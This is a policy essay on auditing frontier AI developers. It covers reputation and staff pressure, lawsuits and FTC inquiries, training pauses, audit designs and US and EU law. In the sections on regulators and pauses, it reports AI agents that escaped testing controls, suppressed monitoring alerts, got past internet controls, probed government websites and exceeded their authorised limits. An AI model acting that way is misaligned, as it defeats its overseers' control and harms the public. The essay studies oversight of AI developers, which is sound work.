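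Blame may spread to developers that did nothing wrong. Anthropic has warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues found that American sales of other German cars fell after Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal.

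Insurers have so far given developers little reason to want a clean audit, because an insurer that avoids the whole industry doesn't reward its more careful members. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that insurers were reluctant to cover OpenAI and Anthropic against very large claims, and that several had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

### Staff

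Employees can see a broken promise without waiting for an auditor, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September with a public warning. He said the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with much of the warning but was still working there weeks later. Coxon's case is evidence that the reputation attracts people, but one resignation at a company of about 5,300 employees is little evidence of how many would leave over a broken commitment.

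In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. The employees were defending him, but many also had shares whose value depended on the company. A developer can't ignore a threat from most of its staff, but the staff may use that threat against the people who are meant to oversee the company.

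### Regulators and courts

Several of the cases against OpenAI are unrelated to Hugging Face. Florida had already sued it in June over the harm ChatGPT allegedly does to users (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued in October on consumer protection grounds. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

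The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened its inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. In October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on incidents and safeguards and for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a voluntary safety promise may become enforceable once a company has used it in marketing to win customers. The FTC had announced no violation when it confirmed the inquiry.

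The attack did lead to new cases. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a nonprofit law group sued on September 29. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further development (Sostav, *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*).

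California's suit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, is the most relevant to safety commitments. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He claims that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its testing created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

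California is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about five minutes. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, with each misleading communication counted as a separate violation. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company much more than either sum.

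California's SB 53 also penalises a developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute was partly about whether the framework required certain safeguards for any model with high cyber capability, or only for one that could also work autonomously for long periods. Vague wording in a framework therefore gives the developer a defence, even under a law that directly punishes broken commitments.

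A large fine may not be enough to deter a developer from breaking its commitments. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement about its privacy promises. Its shares rose on the day the amount became known, apparently because investors had feared worse.

### Pauses and the shelved model

Developers have also chosen to pause their own work. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, as it announced on August 18. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

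OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past internet controls on September 20, while Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

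These decisions were probably expensive. OpenAI's revenue was growing by nearly 50% a quarter. If a two-week pause delayed that growth by two weeks, a $10 billion quarter would become a $9.4 billion one. That $600 million loss is probably an overestimate for the first few months, since training affects future products more than current sales. But shelving a flagship model also helps competitors, and thezvi thought in late October that Anthropic clearly had the best model available. OpenAI still launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October.

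Judging by the companies' explanations, incidents and internal tests prompted these pauses. Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the July attack itself. METR published its investigation on August 26, eight days after OpenAI announced the first pause, though its investigators may have influenced OpenAI privately before then. Outside auditors have more clearly prompted smaller changes, such as the repairs OpenAI made to its monitoring after METR and Redwood attacked it. No public audit finding is known to have stopped a training run or a release.

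It isn't clear that fear of losing trust caused the pauses either. OpenAI's leaders may have worried about another attack, lawsuits, or what the model would do. A developer that holds back a model because its own tests alarmed it is behaving well, but outsiders learn little about how it would respond to an auditor's warning that it disagreed with.

### Does reputation already discipline developers?

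People who think reputation restrains developers can point to the pauses, and to costly choices by Anthropic such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests aggressively. They argue that a company that expects to sell to businesses and governments for decades has to avoid looking reckless. One quarter's revenue would not show the effect, because large customers take time to switch.

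The opposing view is that buyers reward capability and bear little of the harm. OpenAI's strong quarter and the studies of environmental violations both fit this view. I find it more convincing for promises that protect people other than the buyers, where nearly all the visible pressure on OpenAI has come from governments and nonprofits. The first view is more plausible for failures that customers would notice, such as an agent that deletes their files.

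*Trust AI Regulation?*, by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues (2024), uses an evolutionary model to show what would have to change for users to discipline developers. In the model, users decide whether to trust AI systems, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to regulate effectively, which costs them more. Members of each group gradually copy whichever strategy earns the most. Without further incentives, regulators save money by regulating poorly, developers then cut corners, and users stop trusting the systems. Rewarding effective regulators can help if the AI isn't too risky for users. Trust can also develop if users trust AI systems only when regulation is effective, as long as effective regulation isn't too expensive.

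A simpler calculation illustrates part of the reasoning. Suppose a regulator gains b from each user who trusts the system, and good oversight costs it k per user. A share d of users can tell good oversight from bad and trust the system only when oversight is good, while the rest always trust it. The regulator earns b − k per user with good oversight and (1 − d)b with bad oversight, so it gains more from good oversight only if d is greater than k/b. If good oversight costs 30% of what trust is worth, more than 30% of users must be able to recognise it.

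An AI auditor is in a similar position, and 30% seems a lot to expect. Few ChatGPT users could tell METR's access at Anthropic from the narrower access that OpenAI gave its assessors. A bank or a government department could employ someone who can, and because each buys for many people, a few expert buyers might be enough.

### When openness brings more bad news

A developer that admits more auditors gives them more chances to find something wrong. Suppose an open developer and a closed one each have ten faults. Auditors find half of the open developer's faults and a tenth of the closed developer's, so the public hears of five faults at the open developer and one at the closed one. The closed developer could have 40 faults and still look better. Readers could correct for this by dividing the number of findings by the chance of detection, but hardly anyone knows that chance.

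In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to admit them. A patient who chose the unit with the fewest reported errors might have picked a worse one.

OpenAI may now be worse off for having disclosed problems with its models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's own report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. A rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that not looking for such problems, or not writing them down, is safer.

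But California also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's subpoena responses as "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI defends itself by pointing to the independent report it published. Its openness has given the state evidence and the company a defence, and it is too early to tell which will matter more in court.

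Auditors' records could become evidence too. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS News, says that the FTC planned to request information from METR. A developer that expects an auditor's notes to reach a prosecutor may share less with the auditor. The FTC's subpoenas so far have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have announced the most extensive embedded programmes but also had the best-known incidents, so it is unclear whether their openness attracted the subpoenas.

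Regulators in other fields have penalised companies less for faults they report than for faults they hide. The US Environmental Protection Agency lowers or waives some fines for companies that promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that did this and promised to police themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Companies that volunteer may have been more careful to begin with, and an agency can check a repair to a leaking tank more easily than a fix to an AI model. But the study suggests that an admission can be a good sign about a company, so a simple count of bad news can mislead.

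## Institutional designs compared

Customers seem to pay little extra for promises that mostly protect other people, so a developer may have little extra revenue to lose by breaking them. An audit system can partly make up for this by exposing breaches more often, or by giving someone other than customers the power to punish breaches. Most proposed designs do only one of these.

### What it is worth to repair one link

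Suppose keeping a promise costs a developer 1 per round. An auditor finds 60% of breaches and reports 70% of those, and half of those reports reach the public. The probability p that a breach becomes public is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.21. Under the repeated-audit condition, the trust premium must be at least 1.53 for a patient developer (δ = 0.9) and 4.17 for a less patient one (δ = 0.6).

| Change | p | Minimum R, δ = 0.9 | Minimum R, δ = 0.6 |
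|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 1.53 | 4.17 |
| Reporting rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.41 | 3.47 |
| Finding rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.315 | 1.35 | 3.12 |
| Publication rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.378 | 1.29 | 2.76 |
| All three rise to 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.15 | 1.91 |

A better publication clause would achieve more than hiring a second auditor, and would probably cost less. If the second auditor works independently and is as likely as the first to report a breach, the chance that at least one of them reports it rises from 42% to 66%. But if the developer still keeps half of the reported breaches out of both public reports, p rises only to 0.33 and the less patient developer needs an R of 3.01.

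The ranking depends on the starting figures, which are invented. If auditors found only one breach in ten, wider access would matter most.

### Nine designs

| Design | Link it repairs | Main cost | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Reporting | Auditors must learn unfamiliar systems | Strong, as part of the Gujarat package | Few auditors can replace one another |
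| Pooled or levy funding | Reporting | A small share of developers' spending | Strong, as part of the same package | Developers still control access |
| Back-checks by a second auditor | Finding and reporting | Repeating a sample of the work | Strong in Gujarat, good in accounting | Auditors learn which work the checker will repeat |
| Rotation | Reporting | Lost familiarity | Weak | The developer picks a lenient successor |
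| Several auditors at once | Finding | More staff and more access | Mixed | Auditors share blind spots or split up the topics |
| Licensed private auditors in competition | Finding and reporting | A regulator able to judge auditors | Mostly theory | Developers choose the most lenient licensee |
| Government examiners inside the firm | Finding and penalty | Hundreds of expert staff | Good in banking | The government protects the company |
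| Auditor liability | Reporting | Higher fees and fewer auditors | Moderate, from accounting | Small auditors can't pay |
| Insurance priced on audits | Penalty | Premiums | Moderate, from boilers and nuclear plants | Insurers won't cover the worst harms |

Rotating auditors did little on its own in Gujarat. Using several at once protects better against blind spots, but France has long required listed groups to have two auditors, and researchers haven't found that these groups' accounts are clearly more reliable.

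The four designs that look strongest for AI are a fund that assigns and pays auditors (combining the first two rows), back-checks, licensed auditors, and government examiners.

### A fund that assigns and pays auditors

The most detailed proposal for such a fund in AI comes from Koivula and Tlaie. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, choose one for each job and pay it. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

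Six developers paying these amounts would provide $60 million to $300 million a year. That would be plenty for a field where METR's $71 million in commitments over six months was a large sum.

Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. But the Forum's members are the developers, and a company that disliked a report could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The PCAOB, the American body that inspects auditors, already gets most of its roughly $400 million annual budget from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers.

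Even if the fund found only two or three teams able to test a model for scheming, it could pick one by lottery for a term of two or three years. This would still prevent the developer from choosing the most lenient team.

The fund can't make a developer let the chosen auditor in. Either a law or a contract signed before the draw would have to remove the developer's right to refuse.

Brundage and colleagues also considered having insurers, regulators or large business customers pay for audits, but they didn't recommend a model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The main exception is the evidence from Gujarat, but the reform there didn't change who controlled access to the factories, because the law already required them to admit an auditor.

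### Back-checks

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a random sample of audits, can keep an auditor honest if exposure is likely enough and would lose it enough business. Suppose an auditor has four equal clients, each with a 50% chance of leaving after a bad report. Honestly reporting a problem then costs the auditor an average of 12.5% of its future profit. If the second team repeats 20% of audits and detects a cover-up 80% of the time, a cover-up has a 16% chance of exposure. This is enough to deter the auditor if exposure would cost it all its business. If exposure would cost only half its business, the second team would have to repeat about 31% of audits.

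There are so few AI audits each year that a checker who sampled whole audits might look at only one or two. The checker would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests, interviews and record searches within every audit, which is close to what the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

In 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, meaning that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, the auditors were licensed firms that knew their work might be inspected.

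Auditors also must not know in advance which of their audits will be back-checked. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG or hoped to. AI auditing is a much smaller field, and a checker and the auditor it checks may well be former colleagues, so people from outside the field should select the sample of audits to check.

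### Licensed auditors in a regulatory market

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that the government set the required outcomes and license several private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would develop their own methods, and the government would check whether they achieved the required outcomes.

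Private firms might develop better tests faster than a ministry could, and a government that sets only the goal doesn't have to rewrite its rules whenever the technology changes. Hadfield and Clark added in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that private regulators could adapt their services to countries with different requirements, though they didn't expect such markets to work everywhere.

In a regulatory market, private regulators compete on things like price and convenience, but not on how far they achieve public goals. Otherwise, developers would shop for the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers shopped for ratings. To enforce this limit, the government must be able to tell when a private regulator is failing. This is feasible for common harms, such as faulty medical advice, because the government can count the cases. For a harm that may happen once or never, there is no outcome to count,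 so the government has to judge the regulators' methods instead.

### How should the government pay them?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used a model with 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies to study how a government should reward regulators in such a market. A regulator can invest in good detection tools, which lowers its payoff by 1 and, in the main example, gives it a 0.6 chance of catching an unsafe company. Without these tools, it catches none.

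Companies see what their regulator has done and then decide how to behave. A company can always be safe, always cut corners, or be safe only when its regulator is good. Cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast in the example but risks a disaster, and a company that gets caught has to slow to half the safe speed. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever strategies earn their peers the most.

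A government bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company a regulator catches would fail to keep companies safe. If companies behave well only under a good regulator, that regulator has nobody to catch, so it loses 1 while a bad regulator breaks even. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator 1.2 and taking the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. Under this scheme, a good regulator earns 0.2 and a bad one earns nothing when facing the same companies. In the model, many regulators then invest where society would want companies to be careful, but some become complacent again and unsafe companies return.

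Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can become a hidden bounty if people trust an auditor mainly because it catches offenders. Defenders of METR point to its critical findings as proof of independence. By that standard, an auditor that worked for a well-behaved developer for five years would look captured and have a reason to exaggerate small faults.

The model assumes that the government always discovers what a bad regulator missed. If the government discovered only one missed breach in five, the payment would have to be above 5 instead of above 1, since a bad regulator would usually keep the money. Vigilance payments therefore need good back-checks. The model also leaves out collusion and capture, and it has far more regulators than AI has auditors.

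A more worrying limit is that regulators give up if companies cut corners regardless. A good regulator facing such companies would keep its payment only 36% of the time and lose about 0.57 on average. Bova and colleagues see some benefit in regulators giving up, because it stops them from slowing companies down where the risk is worth taking. For the same reason, they prefer the market to direct government regulation, which removes more unsafe behaviour in the model but also punishes more risks that society would accept.

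The model's main argument for private regulators over public ones depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model, only the reckless company does. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to outsiders, equal to about a fifth of the benefit of having the technology sooner, overregulation was no longer an important concern. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so this argument is weak in the cases that worry people most.

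### Government examiners inside the company

Nuclear power offers a closer precedent for embedded evaluators than bank supervision, the comparison Amodei made. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Its rules require plant owners to give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, provide them with free office space, and ensure that staff don't announce an inspector's arrival. AI developers began offering similar arrangements in 2026, but these are voluntary and developers can withdraw them.

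There is good evidence from banking that examiners reduce risk. In 1983, an office that supervised savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff didn't follow. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that the institutions it oversaw then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

Examiners can also find problems and not act on them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and considered ordering an earlier shutdown, but let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The Commission's inspector general concluded that it had let the plant keep running largely to spare the owner expense.

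American bank examiners keep their ratings confidential, so almost none of their findings reach the public. In the audit game this would make p close to zero, but an examiner can impose a penalty directly, without waiting for customers to react. The public then has to trust the government instead of the developer.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries to decide which work the government should do itself. They concluded that public bodies should be directly involved when the risk is high, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify. For AI, this would include safety-critical evaluations, particularly those that need access to a model's internal reasoning or weights. Private auditors could do much of the rest under public oversight.

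By one estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to examine AI developers, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the whole field of dedicated AI safety evaluators had only a few hundred people. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had far less. A government that wanted an examination team inside every leading developer would have to hire many of the people who now work for private auditors.

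Stein and colleagues propose a sensible division of labour, but reports by public examiners should still go to somebody outside the agency. Davis-Besse's owner would have had more trouble getting a delay if the public had read the inspectors' concerns at the time.

### Liability and insurance

A court can make leniency expensive for an auditor. In the earlier example of an auditor with three equal clients, the chance of exposure had to be 67% to keep the auditor honest if exposure would cost it a quarter of its profit. Raising that loss to all of its profit lowered the required chance to 17%.

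Evidence from accounting gives some support for this. American auditors face stricter liability for accounts that companies use to sell shares to the public than for later annual accounts. Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg (2008) found that accounts for a share sale were more conservative than later ones, and that auditors charged more for them. Companies also change in other ways when they go public, so liability may not explain the whole difference.

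A nonprofit auditor with a few dozen employees could not pay for even a small part of the damage from an AI catastrophe, so unlimited liability would bankrupt it without compensating anyone. Such liability would also discourage people from becoming auditors. A better rule would make auditors liable for hiding a breach or for skipping work they claimed to have done, and protect those who honestly missed something. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protection for auditors who follow established good practice.

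Insurance can give an audit financial consequences even if the public never reads it. The German businessmen who set up boiler inspections in the 1860s also insured the boilers. A closer example is the institute that American nuclear operators created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It grades each plant confidentially, and the mutual company that insures the plants uses those grades to set premiums.

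An insurer can't take away more than the discount it offers, though. If a developer paid $50 million a year for cover and a clean audit saved it 40%, the audit would be worth $20 million, which wouldn't make it keep a promise costing $100 million. The discount would be larger if the developer had to insure against more harm, but AI insurers are instead excluding more harm from their cover. Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI accidents could hit many policyholders at once, and that insurance needs strong liability law behind it, because a developer that never has to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. Governments could create some demand by buying AI only from insured developers, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

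### What the law requires

Illinois is the only American state that requires outside audits of large AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates wanted an audit requirement in both laws, but the final versions left it out (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes how the states' laws differ). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

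The Illinois law, SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a training-compute threshold. From January 1, 2028, they must hire an auditor every year. The version that passed the state's first chamber, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets developers choose and pay their auditor if the fee doesn't depend on the result and neither side has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic therefore could not hire Goodfire, in which it owns a small stake. The rule might not exclude Accenture, because its large commercial partnership with Anthropic may not count as a financial interest.

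The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. It can redact trade secrets and security information but must describe and justify what it removed. State officials receive the redacted version too. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

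Illinois has required something close to the audit system that failed in Gujarat, but without the certificate that auditors there had to renew. The Illinois system has some advantages, including a public report and an anonymous channel for employees, but it has no back-checks. The law also lets a developer change its framework and explain the change up to 30 days later, so an auditor may never test a promise that the developer has dropped.

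California chose to regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. SB 813, approved on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to decide by January 1, 2028, how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. A court may consider an audit when someone sues over harm, but the audit doesn't decide the case. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law does not.

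The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An earlier version covered only audits required by state law, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. If the final law is similar, it will have little effect on frontier safety until California requires frontier safety audits.

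In Europe, the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have independent outside evaluations. In return, regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the EU AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that the duty applies only if the signatory can find qualified evaluators. Meta had not signed the code when they wrote.

The most ambitious proposal is the federal FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on July 23, 2026. It was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Large developers would have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Developers in the "very large" tier would have to retain a licensed verifier continuously, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The verifier would judge whether the framework and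 safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a developer couldn't pass by following a weak framework. PolicyRisk gives the thresholds for this tier as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day.

| Rule | Status | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who licenses the auditor | Who reads the results |
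|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Developer | Nobody | Public and state officials, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | Law, criteria due by 2028 | Developer, if it wants an audit | State agency designates verifiers | No duty to publish audits, but verifiers report yearly on their methods |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No audit required | State keeps a register | No audit required |
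| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from 2027 | No audit required | Nobody | No audit required |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Developer | Nobody | EU AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committee | Developer, from licensed verifiers in the top tier | An under secretary of commerce | The under secretary receives risk and incident reports |

Wherever an audit would happen, the developer picks the auditor. None of these rules creates a common fund or assigns auditors at random, the changes with the best evidence behind them.

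OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, though not the whole bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the power to revoke a verifier's licence but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight would begin too late unless developers have to keep records as events happen. That seems right, since an auditor who arrives a year later can't recover a decision that nobody wrote down, and the problem seems easy to fix.

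The bill might also replace state rules. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a separate June draft, the Great American AI Act, combined audits twice a year with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. If Congress passed a similar bill, the audits in Illinois might never start.

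### The case against mandates

Compulsory audits can turn into checklists. An auditor that must certify compliance with a legal list protects itself best by asking for a document under each heading, and a developer can produce those documents without making anything safer. This is more likely if a law creates more demand for audits than skilled auditors can meet. Brundage and colleagues worry that a low threshold for audits would encourage firms to produce poor ones. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, which gives the field a little time to grow.

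A mandate can also protect bad auditors. From 1975, American financial rules gave official weight to bond ratings from a few recognised agencies. Issuers needed those ratings whether or not investors believed them, and new agencies struggled to gain recognition. The agencies kept their business even after their ratings of mortgage bonds proved wrong in 2008. Licensed AI auditors could become just as hard to replace, especially if the government has only five or six of them and needs them all to stay open.

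Standards that lag behind the technology are a more immediate problem. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has hardly any. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it, although developers can now also improve results by using more computing power when a model runs. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its size thresholds for developers, with a review at least every two years and 180 days' notice of any change, so the models that prompted a change would be out of date by the time it took effect.

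More auditors and regulators also mean more places where secrets can leak. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and traded on company results that were not yet public. A stolen audit report could do more harm, because it could describe the weaknesses in a developer's defences. Illinois lets developers keep documents on their own premises and restrict note-taking, which reduces the risk but slows the auditor down and makes a later back-check harder.

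These objections count against detailed mandates more than against mandates in general. A short law could require developers to admit an auditor they didn't choose, keep records, and publish the auditor's conclusions with a list of redactions. It could leave the tests to the auditors and have a second team repeat a sample of their work. The law would still need a competent agency to administer it, and a badly run agency could do more harm than the voluntary system, because the public would trust its approval more than it now trusts a developer's word.
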